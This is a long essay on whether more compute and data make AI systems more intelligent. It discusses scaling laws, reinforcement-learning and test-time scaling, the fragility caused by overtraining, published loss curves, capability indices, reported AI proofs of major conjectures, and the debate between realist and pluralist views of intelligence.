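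For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16, so the loss is about 1.94. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold takes about 100 times the compute. The size term then falls to 0.04 and the data term to 0.09, for a loss of about 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in compute would reduce the loss to about 1.75, an improvement about half as large.

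These losses are easier to interpret as probabilities. The first hundredfold increase raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token from about 14% to about 16%, and an ideal predictor would reach only 18%. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms together multiply effective compute about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold increase would take about two years if those trends continued.

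Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, the scores were 65.1% and 54.4%. This is good evidence that the earlier models had the wrong balance of parameters and data. But it compares only two large runs, and Chinchilla also had a slightly different training algorithm and way of dividing text into tokens.

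The constants were less reliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the runs from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. The published formula fitted these points badly for two reasons. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset, and the fitting software had stopped too early. Stopping early also made the margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

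The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They imply a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the published constants implied about 70. The table compares the losses from the two sets of constants.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
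| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| No limit | 1.4 trillion | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two versions predict nearly the same loss for Gopher and Chinchilla, which are close to the range of the original experiments. Their predictions differ more for larger models. With the new constants, 100 times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12, and the remaining room for improvement is much smaller. A scaling law that predicts the next training run well can therefore still be a poor guide to where improvement will end.

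### Why the curve might be a power law

Besiroglu and colleagues note that theorists have used the published constants to try to explain the curves. A power law could arise from the way models learn patterns in text. Suppose text contains a vast number of separate patterns, and the kth most common has a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.34. A model learns the most common patterns first, and the number it can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, N. The total frequency of the patterns it hasn't learned is then roughly proportional to 1/N^0.34. If each missed pattern adds a similar amount to the loss whenever it appears, this gives the size term in the formula.

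This explanation would fit the finding that a network's shape hardly matters, because the slope would come from the text. It would also explain the diminishing returns, since each increase in size adds rarer patterns than the last. But the calculation assumes a power law in the data, and a full explanation would have to account for that power law. The calculation also treats patterns as separate items, when learning one general rule might let a model handle many rare cases at once.

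### When data run short

If the amount of training data stays fixed, making models larger soon helps very little. With the 2022 constants, a model ten times the size of Chinchilla trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss only 0.05 lower, and no model trained on that much text could get below 1.85. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion, more than 150 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

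A token count also doesn't measure the quality of the text. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that larger datasets would help only if the text was good. Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work by Bi and others in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data. A laboratory that can't find more text might therefore benefit from selecting better text. It could also train on the same text several times, but the formula gives no estimate of how much that would help, because every run in the experiments behind it ended before the model had gone through its dataset once.

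Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of high-quality data may be fairly easy to overcome, because AI systems can generate new data by acting in simulations and in the real world. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers already does something like this. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

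### Scaling reinforcement learning

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether reinforcement learning improves models as predictably as pretraining, the initial training on text. They used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. In most of their experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters worked repeatedly through about 53,000 math problems, making 16 attempts at each problem on each pass. They measured the model's success rate on 1,000 of the problems that they had kept out of training.

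A success rate can't rise above 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R is the success rate after compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. R_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and s sets the steepness. With a steepness of 2, close to the paper's estimate for its best method, twice C_mid yields 80% of the total gain, four times yields 94% and ten times yields 99%. Beyond that, more compute adds very little unless something else changes.

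In a test on one very long run, the curve was fitted to the first 50,000 processor-hours and extended to 100,000. The later results followed it closely.

The ceiling depended on the training method. The best method had a ceiling of about 61%, plus or minus two percentage points. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer solutions slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Some methods that were ahead at first fell behind as compute grew, which supports Sutton's advice to prefer methods that make good use of compute.

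For the growth claim, this means extra compute brought steady, predictable gains only up to a limit set by the method, the model and the problems. Raising the limit took a larger model or a better method. The 61% limit applies to one model and one set of problems, so it is weak evidence of where reinforcement learning in general will level off.

### More time to reason

A trained model can also use more compute when it answers a question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between extending one line of reasoning, producing many complete answers and combining them, and searching through partial answers. Producing many answers works because some will be right by luck. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one correct answer 89% of the time. But the system still has to pick out the correct answer, and a majority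 vote will fail if the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that small models given enough compute at test time sometimes outperform much larger ones. But the gains from longer reasoning level off. In *s1* (2025), a model that wrote about 7,300 tokens of reasoning scored 57% on a difficult high-school mathematics competition. The methods tested in that paper eventually stopped improving or reached the limit on how much text the model could handle.

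In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse. In the simplest task, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, then some irrelevant statements about probability, and has to say how many fruits the person has. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable with the probability statements and improved with longer reasoning when the irrelevant material was code.

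In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned for longer. Giving it a few examples of other students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

The largest drop was in DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model. When it was sampled five times on each fruit question with five distracting statements, its accuracy fell from 70% on shorter answers to 30% on longer ones. This doesn't show that length caused the errors, because a model may write more when it is already confused. When Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves, R1's accuracy didn't drop in this way. Claude Opus 4's still did, so longer reasoning does seem to have caused some of that model's errors.

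They designed these tasks to expose weaknesses, and longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. Later work suggests that distraction is a large part of the problem. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compared short and long answers on four benchmarks. Without distracting material, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on the other two. With misleading material added, longer answers were less accurate on all four, for every model tested. These comparisons also sorted answers by length, so confusion may again have caused some of the extra length.

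*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes models that reach the right answer, begin to doubt it, and then reason their way to a wrong one. One proposed remedy is to sample several answers and give the shorter ones more weight in the vote. Remedies like this and the example students reduce the harm in particular settings but aren't a general cure. Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to distract.

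### Extra pretraining that made models worse

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that budget excludes the cost of using the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train small models on far more text because small models are cheap to run. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that the case for this approach is stronger when a model will answer each question many times.

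Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a drawback to this practice. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, for example to teach a model to follow instructions. The researchers compared saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After the same kind of fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on general benchmarks. Its performance was then roughly equal to that of a copy pretrained on half as much text.

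To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Early in training, a model improves faster than it becomes fragile, so more data helps even after fine-tuning. Later, the fragility grows faster, and more data makes the fine-tuned model worse. They did not see this effect in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so larger models may still show the effect if trained on more data.

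*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an approximate formula for the damage done by fine-tuning. When fine-tuning moves the parameters a distance d, the loss on the kind of text used in pretraining rises by about ½ × κ × d². The curvature, κ, measures how sharply the loss bends upward as the parameters move in that direction. A model with a high κ can have a very low loss before fine-tuning and still lose much of its ability after a small change to its parameters.

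Part of the fragility may come from lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) tracked two models whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining. The models' sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply once it began to fall. In one of them, SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The amount of data probably matters too, since Springer and colleagues gave each of their small models a complete learning-rate schedule and still found that those trained on more text were more fragile.

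Watts and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by changing pretraining. Their method shifts the parameters slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes how to lower the loss from there, and applies that correction to the original parameters. This favors parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss much. In a model with 60 million parameters, fine-tuning on computer code then raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.1 instead of 0.5. Small models trained this way also kept benefiting from more pretraining, up to the largest amounts tested.

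The results were weaker in a model with a billion parameters, where they used the method only near the end of training. There, the method reduced the damage by 22% to 35% on three fine-tuning datasets, but in their conclusion they report no improvement on a fourth, a music dataset. So the harm from extra pretraining comes at least partly from the training method, and better methods can reduce it. It isn't yet clear that they eliminate it in large models.

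### From lower loss to greater ability

A lower loss shows that training is working, and it is also some evidence of broader learning. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss on books and Wikipedia articles, and it improved roughly in line with the loss on the kind of web pages used for training. A model that had only learned the quirks of those pages would not have improved this way on the books and articles.

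A given change in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed change in ability. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.05 lower than Gopher's, yet its MMLU score was 7.6 percentage points higher. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, the same in two, and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Those four declines could not be predicted from the difference in average loss.

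Loss and ability can even move in opposite directions. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate constant to the end of pretraining instead of lowering it. Their 8-billion-parameter model finished with a loss 0.127 higher than the best conventional schedule achieved. After fine-tuning, however, it scored 1.1 points higher than the best conventionally trained model on an average of tests of knowledge, truthfulness and instruction-following. With the 2022 constants, reducing loss by 0.127 would take about 100 times more compute. That comparison is rough because the training data were different, but it shows how misleading it can be to rank models by loss when they were trained in different ways.

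Reinforcement learning has a similar issue. When Khatri and colleagues used fewer problems in each training step, the success rate on held-out problems kept rising while scores on other benchmarks stalled. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so some of the improvement was specific to that kind of problem.

Scaling experiments are strong evidence that, with a fixed method, more compute and data improve prediction by amounts researchers can forecast, at least somewhat beyond the range they have tested. Showing that intelligence also grows requires direct measurements of ability, including comparisons across the models companies have released.

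## What frontier AI systems show about compute and ability

Companies publish test scores for nearly every model they release, but until late 2026 they rarely published the loss. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward. It also proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, and cross them only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gave the loss of Claude models and compared loss with a measure of general ability.

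### Loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

Pachocki holds that the many techniques in modern AI mostly make use of intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor (or, equivalently, a compressor) on a very large amount of data. This view is close to the description claim, and it explains why Pachocki thinks we can track progress with a single number.

OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, a public model, reached 0.761 in November 2026, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. The typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for Astra and 48% for the unreleased model. These losses aren't comparable with Chinchilla's because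 they were measured on different text.

Pretraining loss did not fall steadily. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

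Some of that pattern could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the set of held-out code is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord has also pointed out that newer models train on more code, which would improve their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and miscellaneous material. The three losses correlated strongly, which is somewhat reassuring.

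Claude's loss has fallen more smoothly. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on Kaplan's post, lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. The loss fell by about 0.02 a year up to April 2026 and about twice as fast since, though the later rate depends on the unreleased model. Each company measured loss with its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, as the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains.

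Both companies plotted loss against time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's chart as confirmation that pretraining still improves models, but would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead. Without compute figures, the charts can't show how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better ones.

### How a capability index is built

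To compare loss with ability, Kaplan needed a measure of ability that covers models from several years. A single test won't do, because early models score near zero on a hard test and recent ones score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* solves this by combining many tests that overlap in difficulty. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

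score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The constant α sets how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones.

Suppose α is 1 for two tests. On the easier test, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 88%, so Y is two units above X in ability. On the harder test, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 50%, so Z is one unit above Y. Z is therefore three units above X, even though X and Z never took the same test. The real calculation covers about 50 tests and 200 models, and finds the abilities, difficulties and values of α that best fit all the scores together.

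Epoch AI, a research organization, scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful because the zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 isn't 15% more capable than one that scores 130. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people.

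Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. It tests Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI models in their public one, which may favor Claude slightly. Comparisons between models from the same company matter most.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
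| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnets predicted text equally well after pretraining, yet the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first. That is about a fourfold increase in the length of the tasks a model can complete, by Epoch AI's rough conversion. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, or about a twentyfold increase in task length, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

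Loss doesn't reflect these gains because companies measure it before reinforcement learning begins. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. The o1 and o3 models also reason at length before answering, and Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning doesn't lower the loss. Because the loss barely moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining.

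A lower loss still went with a higher score where the later training was more alike. GPT-4.5, a larger model than GPT-4o but not a reasoning model, scored ten points more than GPT-4o. The Claude models of 2026 also line up fairly well:

| Claude model (2026) | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
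| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Only the August model is out of order, but the size of the gains does not track the size of the drops in loss. Loss fell by 0.002 from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 0.011 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, yet the gains were nearly the same, at 4.7 and 4.8 points. According to 机器之心, METR found a similar mismatch at OpenAI, where the sharp acceleration in loss during 2026 brought no comparable acceleration in capability scores.

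Kaplan chose the pairs in the first table to show that loss is a poor basis for a speed limit, so they are more striking than average. Ivanov's study of 19 open-weight reasoning models gives a better idea of the usual pattern. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in their capability scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier. The uncertainty range for that percentage is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models. But it suggests that roughly half of the gain in scores at the open-weight frontier came from better prediction and half from everything else.

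This evidence supports the growth claim only if "computation" and "data" include more than pretraining. Reinforcement learning uses both, so a defender can say that o3 beat GPT-4.5 because it used more compute at other stages. That may well be true. The comparisons distinguish the effect of pretraining from that of later training, but they don't include the compute each model used for reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from extra compute and how much from better methods.

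### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

Another disclosure by Kaplan bears on that missing distinction. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Outside estimates had usually been higher. 10^26 is about 170 times the 6 × 10^23 or so operations that Chinchilla took in 2022. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that a company might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

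*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) uses a common capability scale, much like Epoch AI's, to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 6 × 10^25 operations to train one year would need only 10^25 the next. A company that kept its training runs at 10^26 operations for two years would end up with models as capable as 3.6 × 10^27 operations would have produced at the start.

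Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Since the effects of compute and better algorithms multiply, their shares are fairly compared using logarithms. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, better algorithms account for about 56% of the combined growth. If it improves only threefold, they account for 44%. Which contributed more therefore depends on how accurate the sixfold estimate is, but neither contribution is small in either case.

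A single multiplier is also a simplification because it equates a better algorithm with more compute. That is accurate only if the old algorithm could eventually have reached the same level. In the reinforcement learning experiments of Khatri and colleagues, some methods had lower performance ceilings than others, and no amount of compute would have closed the gap.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found that the importance of method depends on the task. They collected scores on six tests for about 7,000 versions of open-weight models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceeded, which is roughly what good later training can achieve. This score rose along an S-shaped curve as compute grew. On four of the tests, which cover knowledge and reasoning, the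 curve hardly moved from one period to the next, so a model's pretraining compute largely fixed how well it could do. On competition mathematics, the curve kept rising over time, so newer models could do better with the same compute.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models with more compute often scored lower than smaller ones before further training, but the score attainable with further training rose consistently with compute. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts raw performance. This is some of the best evidence for the growth claim, because it holds across thousands of models from many developers. It also shows the claim's limits, since the improvement in mathematics at fixed compute had another cause.

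One could answer that compute also produces better methods. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments, generate training data and carry out reinforcement learning. On this view, the compute that matters is a company's total over several years rather than the amount used in one training run. That makes the growth claim more plausible but harder to test, since nearly any discovery at a well-equipped laboratory could be credited to compute. It also moves the claim away from Sutton's contrast between human ingenuity and general methods, because people still have to think of many of the experiments until AI systems do most of the research.

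### The mathematical results of late 2026

The capability index summarizes tests whose writers already knew the answers. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began to settle famous unsolved problems.

On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best solution to a problem. One such problem is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A long-known fast method always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that doing even slightly better in every case is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson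 in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The question concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each formula has more than two billion billion such products. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that computes it in a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year."

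The same month, an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the values at which a certain function equals zero. Those values determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed.

These results answer the doubt about whether learning from data could succeed on a problem unlike any of the examples. No existing text contained a proof of these statements. The systems had learned from human mathematics, but as Moshkovitz's remark indicates, they produced ideas that weren't in it. Newell and Simon had suggested that insight might come from searching through ways of representing a problem, and these results are the clearest sign so far that trained systems can find such representations.

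It is less clear how much of this is due to lower loss. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. But that model had also been through reinforcement learning and could reason at length, and Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains without extra pretraining compute in mathematics. Forecasting a model's loss is still not enough to predict what it will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

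The proofs by themselves also don't bring AGI much closer under a definition based on breadth. Under the scoring scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics in 2025, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise a system's total.

### Checkable and open-ended work

Mathematics is unusually well suited to the way companies now train models. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the Unique Games Conjecture came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Such a checker can mark every attempt right or wrong, which is what reinforcement learning needs. There is no such checker for a novel, a business strategy or a judgment about which research question is worth years of work. People disagree about their quality, and their consequences may take years to appear.

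In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the systems can do.

If they are right about the chasm, the sufficiency claim has a problem. Many cognitive tasks that a typical person handles, such as settling a family dispute or planning a move, have no checkable answer. Reinforcement learning could keep raising scores in mathematics and programming while doing much less for these tasks. However, the gap could also widen while AI systems improve steadily at both kinds of task, if they improve faster at one. The lack of checkable answers makes open-ended work harder to train for,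 and it also makes progress harder to detect.

Frontier AI systems also struggle with unfamiliar tasks, even when success is easy to check. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives a player small games on a colored grid without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a system can't do well by trying everything. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

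The steep fall in OpenAI's loss had barely begun by then, so those scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They do show that a system could excel at tests of expert knowledge and still learn a simple new game far less efficiently than an ordinary person. A result like this would carry most of the weight under Joscha Bach's standard of learning from little data, but it has very little effect on the capability index, which combines dozens of tests into one score.

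### Is one quantity growing?

The phrase "more intelligence" in the growth claim implies that intelligence is one quantity. Realists about intelligence think it is, or nearly is, and that tests measure it imperfectly. Pluralists think intelligence is a collection of abilities, and that any single score depends on how someone chose to combine them.

Realists can cite the correlations between test scores. In people, scores on very different mental tests tend to rise together, which is why psychologists can summarize them with a single factor, called *g*. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, is skeptical of such scales but accepts much the same pattern in AI models, where a model that does better on one test usually does better on the others. The design of the tests doesn't guarantee this. Ivanov's result favors realism even more, because how well a model predicts ordinary text, which isn't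 a test of any particular skill, accounts for much of the difference in scores on exams in science, mathematics and programming.

Realists can also explain the correlations. If Pachocki is right that one process of compression supplies most of the intelligence, improving that process should raise many abilities together. The theory of universal AI implies the same, because a better general predictor helps in any environment where actions depend on predictions. Uneven results are not a serious problem for this view. People with the same *g* also differ in their abilities, and a general capacity may need training before it shows up in a given skill. This fits Raschka's account of current models, in which pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model use it.

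Realists can add that a poor scale doesn't prove there is nothing to measure. People could tell hotter from colder and build useful thermometers long before thermodynamics explained temperature and gave it an absolute zero. Lewis allows that a future theory might do the same for intelligence.

Lewis's own case is mostly about the size of the differences between models. The index counts the step from 27% to 50% on a test as one unit and the step from 50% to 88% as two, but only because Epoch AI assumed one S-shaped curve. Other curves fit the scores about as well and would give different intervals. The order of the models is much more certain. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so discarding the intervals changes the results very little.

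Epoch AI found that its index began to rise nearly twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Lewis points out that test designers turned to mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning at about the same time. An index that increasingly measures what reasoning models do best would rise faster even if their other abilities improved no faster than before. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

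Measures with natural units have the same weakness. METR's time horizon is measured in minutes, but ability can't be simply proportional to it. The time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, and almost nobody believes that this one update was a larger advance than all previous progress in AI combined.

The pluralist's deeper argument is that the correlations between abilities depend on the group being tested. Human brains resemble one another, and so do language models, which have similar designs and share much of their training text. Each group can therefore have its own common factor, but the two factors match poorly. Lewis imagines a bat scientist who finds that humans have astonishing vision and atrocious sonar. The bat's list of abilities is no more arbitrary than ours. If the pluralist is right, the common factor among language models may reflect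 how companies build them rather than a quantity that people, bats and machines all have in different amounts.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) apply the pluralist view to AI. They call an intelligence "strange" if its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern. A strange intelligence may be superhuman in one field and below human level in another, or make an obvious mistake in otherwise brilliant work. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that reducing it to a single number requires arbitrary choices. Leike and Hutter's result on reference machines supports this claim, since changing the weights of the environments can reverse the ranking of two agents.

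Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a silly error doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Claude Opus 4 had trouble counting an apple and an orange. The same trouble would be strong evidence against a person's general intelligence, because anyone who can write software can count two fruits, but in a language model the two abilities may be largely unrelated. The same reasoning applies to success. A person who proved the Unique Games Conjecture could certainly learn a simple game, but a proof by an AI is much weaker evidence that the AI could learn one.

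The realists' evidence shows that current language models share a strong common factor, but it doesn't show that this factor is intelligence in general, because nearly all the evidence comes from one kind of machine and from tests that suit it. Pluralism is therefore the stronger position for now, although a scale that ranked animals, people and AI systems consistently would be a strong reason to reconsider.

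Much of the evidence about growth holds either way. o3 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a wide range of tests despite its higher loss, and that comparison only requires ranking their scores. Ivanov's estimate that progress at fixed loss is 52% as fast as overall progress is less secure, because it depends on the distances between scores on the index. So does any claim that intelligence as a whole is accelerating or leveling off. The typical-person standard for AGI needs no common scale, because evaluators can compare a system with people one task at a time. They still have to decide which tasks to include, and a list drawn mostly from mathematics and programming would give a very different answer from a list of tasks people do in an ordinary week.

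## The argument that worse results are not always faults

Comparing AI systems with people one task at a time still assumes that a higher score is better. Some critics of the computational view reject that assumption. They point out that a person or an animal may have good reason to settle for a reduced outcome, meaning a result below the best attainable on some measure. Their argument has five steps:

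1. If intelligence is computation over data, then doing a task better takes more computation, more data or both.
2. A reduced outcome therefore shows that a system has too little of one or the other.
3. That shortage is a fault, like a bug in a program, and removing it makes the system more intelligent.
4. But people and animals often get reduced outcomes because they hold back, which saves energy and keeps their options open.
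5. So holding back can be intelligent, and anyone who accepts the computational view will mistake it for a fault.

Step 2 is already too simple, since extra pretraining and longer reasoning made some language models worse. But nobody benefited from those worse results, so they were still faults. The critics need cases in which a worse result was worth having.

### Rao on mediocrity

Steps 4 and 5 draw heavily on the work of Venkatesh Rao, a writer and consultant who published *Survival of the Mediocre Mediocre* on the blog Ribbonfarm in 2018. Rao uses "mediocrity" to mean resistance to optimization. A mediocre performer does a task less well than it could "in order to conserve energy for the indefinitely long haul."

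Rao's main example is the dinosaurs. The big predators excelled at being dinosaurs, but they died out when the asteroid struck. Some unimpressive dinosaurs that could glide or fly a little survived, and their descendants are birds. Rao also says the tiny bones of our ears evolved from jaw bones that were thicker than they needed to be. In each case, a trait that added little at the time became useful later.

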